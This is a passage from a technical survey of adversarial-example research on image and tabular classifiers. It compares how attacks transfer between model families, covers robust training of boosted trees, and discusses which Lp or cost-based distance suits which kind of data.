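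### Transfer between linear models and networks

Researchers can also compare models by making adversarial examples for one and testing them on the others. This works even for models they have no good way to attack directly, but it doesn't measure the minimum distance needed to fool each model.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) separate two influences on the success of a transferred attack: how easy the target is to fool directly, and how closely its gradient aligns with that of the source, the model for which the attacker made the examples. For a small perturbation of fixed L2 length, a transferred attack raises the target's loss by the amount a direct attack would, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

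If the source is a linear model with weights (3, 4) and the target has weights (4, 3), the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25, and the transferred attack is 96 per cent as effective as a direct one. If the target has weights (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the transferred attack has no effect, even though this target is just as easy to fool directly. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the two models differ.

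Szegedy and colleagues tested their six MNIST models on one another's adversarial examples. Each row of the table gives the percentage of training images that the models mislabelled. The number after "Linear" is the weight decay strength, and the last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| Examples made for | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder | Change |
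|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Linear, 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| Linear, 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| Network, 100 units | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Network, 200 units | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
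| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The examples made for the networks and the autoencoder had almost no effect on the linear model with the strongest decay, which mislabelled 21 to 25 per cent of them and 21.2 per cent of unaltered images. But they fooled the linear model with the weakest decay, whose error rose from 6.7 per cent to between 23 and 38 per cent.

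The size of the change matters at least as much as the kind of model. The two networks mislabelled almost half of the examples made for the linear model with the strongest weight decay, where the changes were more than twice as large as those made for the model with the weakest. They mislabelled hardly any of the examples made for the weakest-decay model.

In a separate experiment, Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations. Examples made for one network, with an average change of 0.062, fooled another network trained on the same images 26.2 per cent of the time. Scaling the change up to 0.1 raised the rate to 98 per cent. For a network trained on different images, the same scaling raised the rate from 5.9 to 43 per cent. Random noise of that size caused errors less than 3 per cent of the time, so the direction of the perturbation still mattered.

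### Transfer across six kinds of model

In their 2016 study of transfer, Papernot and colleagues compared six models that classified MNIST images into ten digits. Five were a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. The sixth took a majority vote of the other five.

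The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying 47.20 to 89.29 per cent of the examples, depending on which model they were made for. The neural network was the least vulnerable, misclassifying 0.82 to 38.27 per cent. The majority vote misclassified 44.14 per cent of the examples made for logistic regression.

The tree attack made much smaller changes than the others (1.05 per cent against 11.5 per cent, or L1 distances of about 8 against 90), so the results cannot show whether a tree is a worse source of transferable examples than a network.

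The same imbalance probably explains why trees seemed resistant in one of the study's tests but did worst of all in another. In the first test, Papernot and colleagues trained five copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 images and measured transfer between the copies. More than 94 per cent of the examples made for one logistic regression model also fooled another, compared with at least 49 per cent for networks. Trees seemed more resistant, and Papernot and colleagues suggested that their lack of a gradient might be the reason. But the trees in that test faced only the tree attack's small changes, while in the other test they faced larger changes made for other models.

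Comparing targets on examples from a single source is fairer, because every target is then tested on the same images. On examples made for logistic regression, the SVM changed its label 91.43 per cent of the time and the decision tree 87.42 per cent. The SVM is also linear, so its gradient probably lines up well with the source's. The tree has no usable gradient, so its high rate suggests it is sensitive to almost any widespread change. A test with random noise of the same size would have settled this, but the study doesn't report one.

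Adversarial examples made for most other models could fool Demontis and colleagues' random forests even with small changes, and the team found a likely reason in the trees' thresholds. One tree labelled an image an 8 if one pixel was above 0.002 and a 9 otherwise. That threshold lies halfway between black and the darkest grey the image format can store. The attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, or seven grey levels, and the label changed. An L2 attack alters almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through a tree.

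The low rates at which the neural network was fooled reflect the weakness of a single FGSM step at least as much as the strength of the network. The study's figures include examples made for the network itself, and even these, made with one step at ε = 0.25, fooled it at most 38.27 per cent of the time. Attacks with many steps fooled Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network on every image, with smaller changes on average.

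### Are RBF models really harder to fool?

Kantchelian and colleagues note that their result for the RBF SVM agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues, who had called RBF networks resistant to adversarial examples. Like an RBF SVM, an RBF network measures how close an input is to stored points. FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a shallow RBF network mislabel 55.4 per cent of MNIST images, compared with 99.9 per cent for a shallow softmax model and 89.4 per cent for a maxout network.

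Goodfellow and colleagues call the network resistant because it was unsure of its mistakes, even though it misclassified 55.4 per cent of the adversarial images. Its average confidence was 1.2 per cent on those mistakes and 60.6 per cent on unaltered images. This uncertainty helps only if the system rejects low-confidence answers. The test also doesn't show that such a check would stop an attacker, because FGSM pushes an image away from the correct label without trying to make the network confident in a wrong one.

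The RBF network made fewer errors than the other models on meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to several models and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error on 98.35 per cent of the inputs, the softmax model on 59.8 per cent and the RBF network on none. The researchers could not extend this advantage to deeper models, because every one they tried that was nonlinear enough to resist attack also had a high error on its training images.

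The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on gradients. Kantchelian and colleagues used γ = 0.04, which is in the range where Han and Rubinstein's gradient descent was already unreliable. Kantchelian and colleagues used different digits and attack settings from Han and Rubinstein, so this doesn't prove that the distances they reported are too large, but it makes the SVM's first place doubtful.

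Demontis and colleagues give better evidence that RBF SVMs have some real advantage, because they used γ = 0.01, a value at which Han and Rubinstein's attack had always succeeded. They trained linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models that fit the labels by least squares) and neural networks to tell 8s from 9s. They attacked every model with the same algorithm and the same L2 limits, and repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data. For the nonlinear models, they also started the attack from a second point, in the direction of an image of the other digit, to avoid getting stuck. The nonlinear models still tended to be harder to fool than the linear ones.

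*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) similarly reports that, among SVMs alone, those with polynomial and RBF kernels were more robust and more accurate than one with a linear kernel. An RBF SVM with a narrow kernel did well on both measures.

The paper attributes the linear model's weakness to the distance between the average inputs of the two classes. If the classes are equally common, the average L2 distance from inputs to a linear classifier's boundary cannot exceed half of that distance, counting distances for misclassified inputs as negative. Suppose there is one feature, with one class split evenly between 0 and 1 and the other entirely at 0.5. Both classes average 0.5, so the limit for a linear classifier is zero. An RBF SVM can put boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75, so that every input is 0.25 from the nearest boundary.

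RBF SVMs therefore seem to be more robust than linear models, but their apparent advantage over all the other families may come from the attack, which searched only locally. The same doubt applies to Yadav and colleagues' finding that kernel models were more robust than ordinary networks, since their attacks also searched locally.

### Differences within a family

Demontis and colleagues trained two versions of each model, one with strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple) and one with weak or no regularisation. The two versions had similar accuracy, but in all five families the strongly regularised one was harder to fool. If a carefully regularised network is harder to fool than a poorly regularised SVM, the difference may therefore come from the regularisation instead of the family.

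Gradient size was a good guide to which models within a family were easier to fool, but not across families. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. One possible reason is that rescaling a model's score changes its gradient but not its decision boundary.

### Trees and networks on ten digits

The exact minimum for trees allows a closer comparison with networks. In Chen and colleagues' verification tests on all ten MNIST digits, the smallest L-infinity change that fooled ordinary boosted trees averaged 0.011, or about three grey levels. On a network, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.13 to reach the easiest wrong label, and iterative FGSM needed 0.14.

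The network's two figures are upper bounds on its minimum distance, but a certificate can give a lower bound. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) gives a lower bound of about 0.007 for images that an ordinary MNIST network labels correctly. The trees' 0.011 lies between this bound and the attacks' results, so the figures don't strictly prove that trees are easier to fool. The figures also come from two different networks. However, the order would reverse only if both attacks overstated the distance more than tenfold, which seems unlikely.

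### Trees trained to resist attack

Much of the trees' weakness comes from how ordinary training chooses thresholds. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in every image of the digit 2 and white (1) in every image of a 6. Thresholds of 0.002 and 0.5 separate the training images equally well, so training may choose either. An attacker can push a 2 across the 0.002 threshold by raising the pixel one grey level, but has to raise it halfway to white to cross the 0.5 threshold.

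In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) plotted the thresholds of boosted trees trained on MNIST 2s and 6s. Ordinary trees often split close to 0 or 1, and more than 80 per cent of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. Their robust trees almost always split between 0.3 and 0.7, as expected from training against changes of up to 0.3.

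Their training method bounds the damage by treating the trees as independent, as Chen and colleagues' verification method does at first. It then picks the splits that minimise the resulting loss. The bound was close to the exact value. The table shows the error on 2s and 6s when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.3. The figures under attack are exact.

| Boosted trees | Error, unaltered images | Error under attack |
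|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.4% | 89.6% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Chen and colleagues' robust training | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's robust training | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Even stumps, which test one pixel each, had an error of 9.1 per cent under attack after robust training. The logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an error of 99 per cent at the smaller limit of 0.25. That model separated 3s from 7s, a different task, but FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so a weak attack cannot explain the gap.

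Chen and colleagues' method in the table scores each possible split by its worst result when examples near the threshold can cross it. To save time, it checks only four cases: no example crosses, all go left, all go right, or the two sides swap. In their own tests, the average exact minimum L-infinity distance needed to fool the model rose from 0.064 to 0.315 for boosted trees and from 0.121 to 0.341 for random forests, with almost no loss of accuracy. The boosted trees also became harder to fool under L1 and L2, although the training considered only L-infinity.

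Chen and colleagues, a different group, improved on this result in their work on Twitter spam. Across four datasets, their training increased the average minimum L-infinity distance needed to fool boosted trees to 2.78 times that under ordinary training, and random forests to 3.52 times. Relative to the earlier robust method, the distances were 1.25 and 1.7 times as large.

### Robust trees against robust networks

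Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with published results for convolutional networks trained for provable robustness. An attack gives a lower bound on a network's error, and a certificate gives an upper bound. For the trees on these datasets, the two bounds are equal.

| Data and limit | Model | Error, unaltered images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Robust trees | 2.68% | 12.46% |
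| | Network, Wong | 13.52% | 26.16 to 26.92% |
| | Network, Xiao | 2.67% | 7.95 to 19.32% |
| | Network, Gowal | 1.66% | 6.12 to 8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Robust trees | 14.15% | 23.17% |
| | Network, Wong and Kolter | 21.73% | 31.63 to 34.53% |
| | Network, Croce | 14.50% | 26.60 to 30.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust trees | 58.46% | 74.69% |
| | Network, Xiao | 59.55% | 73.22 to 79.73% |
| | Network, Dvijotham | 59.38% | 67.68 to 70.79% |
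| | Network, Gowal | 50.51% | 65.23 to 67.96% |

When the ranges for two of these models don't overlap, it is certain which is more robust. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees were more robust than both networks. On MNIST, they were more robust than Wong's network but less robust than Gowal's. Xiao's MNIST network has a worse guarantee than the trees, but its true error could be as low as 7.95 per cent, so it may be more robust than they are.

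On CIFAR-10, Gowal's and Dvijotham's networks were more robust than the trees, which mislabelled more than half of the unaltered images. Networks trained on PGD examples do far better on this dataset, though their robustness is not guaranteed. Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 45.8 per cent of the images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with the same limit, compared with 25.3 per cent for the trees. A stronger attack would lower the network's figure somewhat. Trees that test one pixel at a time can recognise centred digits, but they are poorly suited to objects that vary in position and colour.

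Andriushchenko and Hein consider their method most useful for tabular data, such as medical or financial records. They compared models on images because research on the robustness of networks had no established tabular datasets. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) later tested more than 200 models on five tasks from finance, healthcare and security, but all were deep learning models. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether trees or networks are easier to fool on tabular data, where people most often choose trees.

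## Which distance suits which kind of data?

Pixels all measure the same kind of thing, so it makes sense to treat a change of 0.1 the same way in any of them. The features of a spam filter differ much more. A spammer can delete a hashtag for free but may have to rent a new server to change another feature. The right distance therefore depends on what the features mean and how an attacker can change them.

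### The case for each distance

L2 became the default distance for images largely out of habit. Szegedy and colleagues used it for the L-BFGS attack without defending the choice, and Kantchelian and colleagues observed that earlier research on gradient-based attacks had adopted it implicitly. L2 does have practical advantages. The squared distance has a smooth gradient, and it penalises one large change more than many small changes that add up to the same amount. The small changes are often harder to see.

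The L-infinity distance suits data measured to a known precision. If each of a hundred temperature readings may be wrong by up to half a degree, an L-infinity limit of half a degree covers every combination of such errors. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument only for problems with well-separated classes. If the classes lie close together, a change of half a degree could change the correct answer.

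L0 suits an attacker who can reach only a few features but can set those to any value, such as someone who controls three of the hundred thermometers. Papernot and colleagues were thinking of malware. Some features may be harder to reach than others, so Kantchelian and colleagues' exact solver also accepts a separate weight for each feature and minimises the total weight of the features changed.

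The L1 distance suits counts, such as the keyword counts in the PDF study, because the attacker's effort depends on how many items she adds. The table compares two ways of adding ten keywords to a file.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one keyword | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One copy each of ten keywords | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |

Only L1 gives both changes the same size. L0 is the better measure if the attacker can paste copies without extra effort but has to work out how to disguise each new keyword.

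Carlini and Wagner declined to rank the distances and wrote that each domain needs its own distance. They built attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity because most earlier work had used one of them, and because researchers had claimed that defensive distillation was secure under two of them. These three are still the usual choices for images, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

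### MNIST perturbations on a common scale

Two inequalities make it possible to compare attacks that report different distances. For a perturbation of n features,

largest change ≤ L2 ≤ √n · largest change

L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √n · L2

The left-hand limits are reached when only one feature changes, and the right-hand limits when all features change equally. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these inequalities to extend its results from L2 to L1 and L-infinity. The paper's general inequality for any two Lp distances swaps the two norms, but the special cases above are correct.

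For MNIST, √n is 28. No pixel can change by more than 1, so a change to k pixels has an L1 distance of at most k and an L2 distance of at most √k. In the table, the figures without "up to" or "at least" come from the experiments, and the others follow from these limits. The Carlini-Wagner figures are for random targets.

| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | up to 784 | up to 196 | up to 7 | 0.25 |
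| L-BFGS, two networks | up to 784 | up to 45 and 51 | 1.62 and 1.82 | at least 0.058 and 0.065 |
| JSMA | 32 | up to 32 | up to 5.7 | up to 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 16 | up to 16 | up to 4 | up to 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | up to 784 | up to 49 | 1.76 | at least 0.063 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | up to 784 | up to 125 | up to 4.5 | 0.16 |

FGSM's L2 distance is lower than 7 if the attacker keeps pixels between 0 and 1. More than 80 per cent of MNIST pixels are at one end of this range. If the attack would push half of those out of the range, they stay unchanged, so about 470 pixels change and the L2 distance is about 5.4.

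Each attack looks poor under a distance it was not designed for. JSMA changes few pixels, but turning even one black pixel white gives the largest possible L-infinity distance. FGSM has a low L-infinity distance but may change most of the image. L-BFGS produces a perturbation with a much smaller L2 distance than the FGSM limit allows, but its objective does not favor leaving pixels unchanged, so it can do as badly as FGSM under L0. The table does not rank the attacks, even within a column, because the networks and targets differ and because FGSM's size is a fixed limit while the others are averages.

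Comparisons between datasets also need care, because image sizes differ. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST, or 2 per cent of the image, and 410 on ImageNet, or less than 0.5 per cent. The ImageNet network therefore looks 26 times as hard to fool when the change is measured in pixels, but more than four times as easy when it is measured as a share of the image.

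### Binary features, colours and whole numbers

If every feature is 0 or 1, L1 and L2 give no information beyond L0. L-infinity is useless as a limit because a bound below 1 allows no changes, while a bound of 1 allows any change.

An attack can understate the change needed to fool a classifier if it gives yes-or-no features fractional values. Kantchelian and colleagues note that programs for training trees generally split such features at 0.5. A solver that treats the feature as continuous can therefore cross the threshold with a change of about 0.5, although the smallest real change is 1. To prevent this, the user has to specify which values are possible.

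With colour images, L0 can count either pixels or individual colour values. JSMA counts each colour value separately. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its colours change, because they don't consider an attacker who can alter one colour but not the others a meaningful threat. They used both counts when they compared their attack with JSMA. The L0 distance for the same perturbation can differ by a factor of up to three depending on which count is used, and this also complicated the tests of σ-zero.

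Saved images also need whole-number pixel values, usually from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner write that most earlier work ignored this requirement, except for JSMA, which sets pixels only to 0 or 255. Rounding rarely matters for FGSM with ε = 0.1, which moves each pixel by about 25 levels, but it can erase smaller perturbations.

Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack on ImageNet had an average distance of 0.32. If an attacker spread a perturbation of that length evenly over all 268,203 colour values, each would change by about a sixth of a level, and rounding to whole levels when saving the image would restore the original. Each changed value in a saved image must differ by at least one level, or 1/255, so a saved image at a distance of 0.32 can differ from the original in at most about 6,700 values, or 2.5 per cent of them. Even so, Carlini and Wagner could always repair an attack that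 rounding had broken.

### Boosted trees trained against L0 attacks

Training a model to resist one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. Kantchelian and colleagues found this when they used a method they call adversarial boosting to harden boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s. Before adding each of the 1,000 trees, they used their fast L0 attack to change up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, pushing the score as far as possible towards the wrong label. They then fitted the new tree to the original and altered images together, all with the correct labels.

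They chose 28 pixels because this is the length of the image's diagonal and because changing so few pixels would not make a human read a 2 as a 6. The trees also had to be deeper, with up to six tests on each path instead of four. The hardened model's test error was 0.20 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for the original, a difference of one image.

The hardened trees appeared more robust under L0 than any other model in the study, including the RBF SVM that had previously ranked first. But under L1, L2 and L-infinity, they were easier to fool than the original trees, which had already been among the weakest models.

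The loss of robustness under L1, L2 and L-infinity is more certain than the gain under L0, because the solver did not finish its search on the hardened trees. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, the perturbations it found were smaller than the exact minima for the original trees, and the true minima for the hardened trees can be no larger. Under L0, it found only larger changes than the original trees required, but it may have missed smaller ones.

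Kantchelian and colleagues do not explain the losses. One possible cause is that the hardened trees use more pixels but still split them close to black or white. Suppose three models test pixels that are black in the original image. The first tests one pixel, and the other two take a majority vote over 61, so an attacker has to change 31.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
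| One pixel, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 61 pixels, threshold 0.01 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 61 pixels, threshold 0.5 | 31 | 15.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The second model withstands any change to 28 pixels, so training against such changes does not require its thresholds to move. But it is less robust than the first model under the other three distances. The third model is at least as robust as the first under all four.

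This would also explain why protection did carry over to L1 and L2 when other researchers trained boosted trees on the same digits against L-infinity changes. Such training pushes thresholds towards the middle of the range, which makes each pixel harder to flip under all three distances.

### Training against several distances at once

A defender who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can train against several. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains CIFAR-10 networks with limits of 8/255 under L-infinity, 0.5 under L2 and 12 under L1. The table shows how large a perturbation within each limit can be under the other distances.

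| Limit | Largest L1 | Largest L2 | Largest L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 96 | 1.7 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 28 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 1 |

None of these limits allows every perturbation that another allows, so a network that resists all perturbations within one limit may still fail within the others. Defenses against different kinds of perturbation can also conflict. In a linear model whose weights have a fixed L2 norm, spreading the weights over many features protects against L1 changes but makes the model more vulnerable to L-infinity changes.

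*Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with four others designed for several distances. The simplest method averages the losses from the separate attacks. Multi steepest descent builds a single attack by trying a step for each distance and keeping the one that raises the loss most. Extreme-norm adversarial training uses only L1 and L-infinity attacks. The fourth is RAMP (Robust Method against Multiple Perturbations).

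Leaving out L2 may seem careless, but for a linear model the other two distances cover it. Suppose the score g is positive, and ignore the limits on pixel values. The model resists all L1 changes up to ε₁ if g > ε₁‖w‖∞, where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight, and all L-infinity changes up to ε∞ if g > ε∞‖w‖₁. Multiplying the two conditions gives

g² > ε₁ε∞ · ‖w‖∞‖w‖₁ ≥ ε₁ε∞ · ‖w‖₂²

The last step holds because each squared weight is at most its absolute value times the largest absolute weight. Dividing by ‖w‖₂² and taking the square root shows that the L2 distance to the boundary, g/‖w‖₂, is greater than √(ε₁ε∞). With the CIFAR-10 limits of 12 and 8/255, this bound is 0.61, above the L2 limit of 0.5. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, because their boundaries can curve inwards between the two regions.

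Results for several distances can also be hard to compare because researchers define the combined result differently. Robustness to the union of several attacks usually means the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under all of them. *Generalist++* uses "union" for the average of the accuracies under L-infinity and L2. If a network keeps 60 per cent accuracy under one attack and 40 per cent under the other, the average is 50 per cent. But the share of images labelled correctly under both attacks is at most 40 per cent, and it could be zero if the attacks fail on entirely different images.

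### Do these distances match what people see?

Two images can look almost the same and still be far apart. Suppose a digit contains a vertical white stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, so the L0 and L1 distances are both 40, the L2 distance is 6.3 and the L-infinity distance is 1. The L2 distance is more than three times the average that L-BFGS needed to fool the two networks in the table.

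Szegedy and colleagues noted that pictures of one object from different viewpoints can be far apart in pixel space. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends this to a general objection to training against norm-bounded perturbations, which cannot represent many of the realistic ways images vary.

Changes of the same size can differ in how visible they are. JSMA changes a pixel by 1 whether it raises or lowers it, but Papernot and colleagues thought the lowered pixels were harder to see. Their online participants read 90.5 per cent of the digits correctly when pixels were lowered and 90 per cent when they were raised. But people can read a digit correctly and still notice that it has been changed, so these results don't settle whether lowered pixels are harder to see.

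None of the four distances depends on where the changed pixels are. Adding 32 scattered white specks to a black background is the same size of change as thickening a stroke with 32 white pixels. Papernot and colleagues found that a simple measure of roughness, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, was always higher for their altered digits than for unaltered ones. They warned that this measure might not detect attacks on other data.

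Carlini and Wagner's images suggest that the best distance for hiding a change depends on the picture. On MNIST, their L0 changes were noticeable, almost all their L2 changes were invisible, and a few of their L-infinity changes were visible. On CIFAR-10, they could not distinguish any image altered by their L2 or L-infinity attack from the original. They relied on their own impressions and did not run a controlled test.

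Goodfellow and colleagues describe a popular approach in computer vision that approximates how different two images look by the distance between their internal representations in a neural network, rather than by a sum over pixels. They point out that adversarial examples expose a flaw in this measure, because two images can look identical to a person and still have representations that belong to different classes. An attacker could exploit the same weakness in the network that measures the distance.

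The main argument for keeping simple distances is that they give a clear test. Anyone can check whether a perturbation stays within an L2 limit of 0.5, and a solver can sometimes prove that no perturbation within that limit succeeds. Kantchelian and colleagues ignored how an attacker would produce the altered features in practice, because they wanted to measure the robustness of the models themselves.

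A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* argues that a model that fails against FGSM cannot be robust in any meaningful sense. For images, this argument is convincing if the limit on the perturbation is small enough that the correct label stays the same. A model that passes may still fail when someone moves the object or changes the lighting.

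### Distances based on an attacker's costs

For security data, how a change looks may matter less than how difficult or damaging it is for the attacker. In their work on Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues object that the usual Lp distances treat all features, and both increases and decreases, the same. Removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency could avoid detection by removing the mining function, but then it would earn nothing. An attacker who sends more tweets than 99 per cent of users may change a feature in her favour but also attract attention.

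They rate the cost of changing each feature in each direction as negligible, low, medium or high. One of their cost measures gives these categories weights of 1, 2, 4 and infinity and adds up the weighted absolute changes across features. This is the weighted L1 distance that Lowd and Meek used for email, with separate weights for increases and decreases.

Suppose a spammer can evade the filter either by lowering one feature by 0.05, with medium effort, or by raising another by 0.15, with negligible effort. Under unweighted L1, the first attack is a third the size of the second. If the features are weighted by effort, at 4 and 1, the first attack measures 0.20 and the second 0.15, so the spammer should choose the second.

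Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees to detect spam links from 25 features, such as the number of hashtags and the geographical distance between the servers a link passes through. The features run from 0 to 1. For one model, they assumed in training that an attacker could change a feature by up to 0.12 if the cost of changing it was negligible, 0.06 if it was low, 0.03 if it was medium, and not at all if it was high. They compared their models with trees from an earlier training method that allows the same L-infinity change to every feature. The last column shows the average cost of the cheapest successful attack under the weights above.

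| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate links flagged | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-based, limits as above | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-based, medium and high costs merged | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

Their main result is a 10.6-fold rise in attack cost, from 0.010 to 0.106. The L-infinity model with the largest limit raised the cost even more, by a factor of 15.6, but it flagged almost 12 per cent of legitimate links as spam. The cost-based models raise the attack cost with fewer false alarms. The last model in the table beats the first L-infinity model in every column.

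The cost model may not explain all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues also used a training algorithm that had outperformed the earlier method even when both trained against L-infinity changes. The ordinary model had only 30 trees, while the others had 150 deeper ones, so model size may also explain part of the gap between ordinary and robust training.

Many recent tests on tabular data still use L-infinity, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. This puts ages and incomes on a common scale, but one based on how much each feature varies in the data, which may have little to do with how hard it is to change. A yes-or-no feature that is true in half of all records has a standard deviation of 0.5, so flipping it is a change of 2 standard deviations, compared with about 10 for a feature that is true in only 1 per cent of records.

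Flipping a yes-or-no feature changes it by at least 2 standard deviations. The 2026 attacks used limits of at most 0.3 on phishing data and 0.5 on household network traffic. Within such limits, an attack can change a yes-or-no feature only by giving it an impossible value, as the attacks on phishing data did.

One way to exclude impossible inputs is to list the changes an attacker can make. Chen and colleagues describe a model by Kulynych and colleagues in which each possible input is a point in a network, and each link has the cost of turning one input into another. The distance is the lowest total cost of reaching an input that the classifier gets wrong. The defender needs a realistic cost for every link to use this model.
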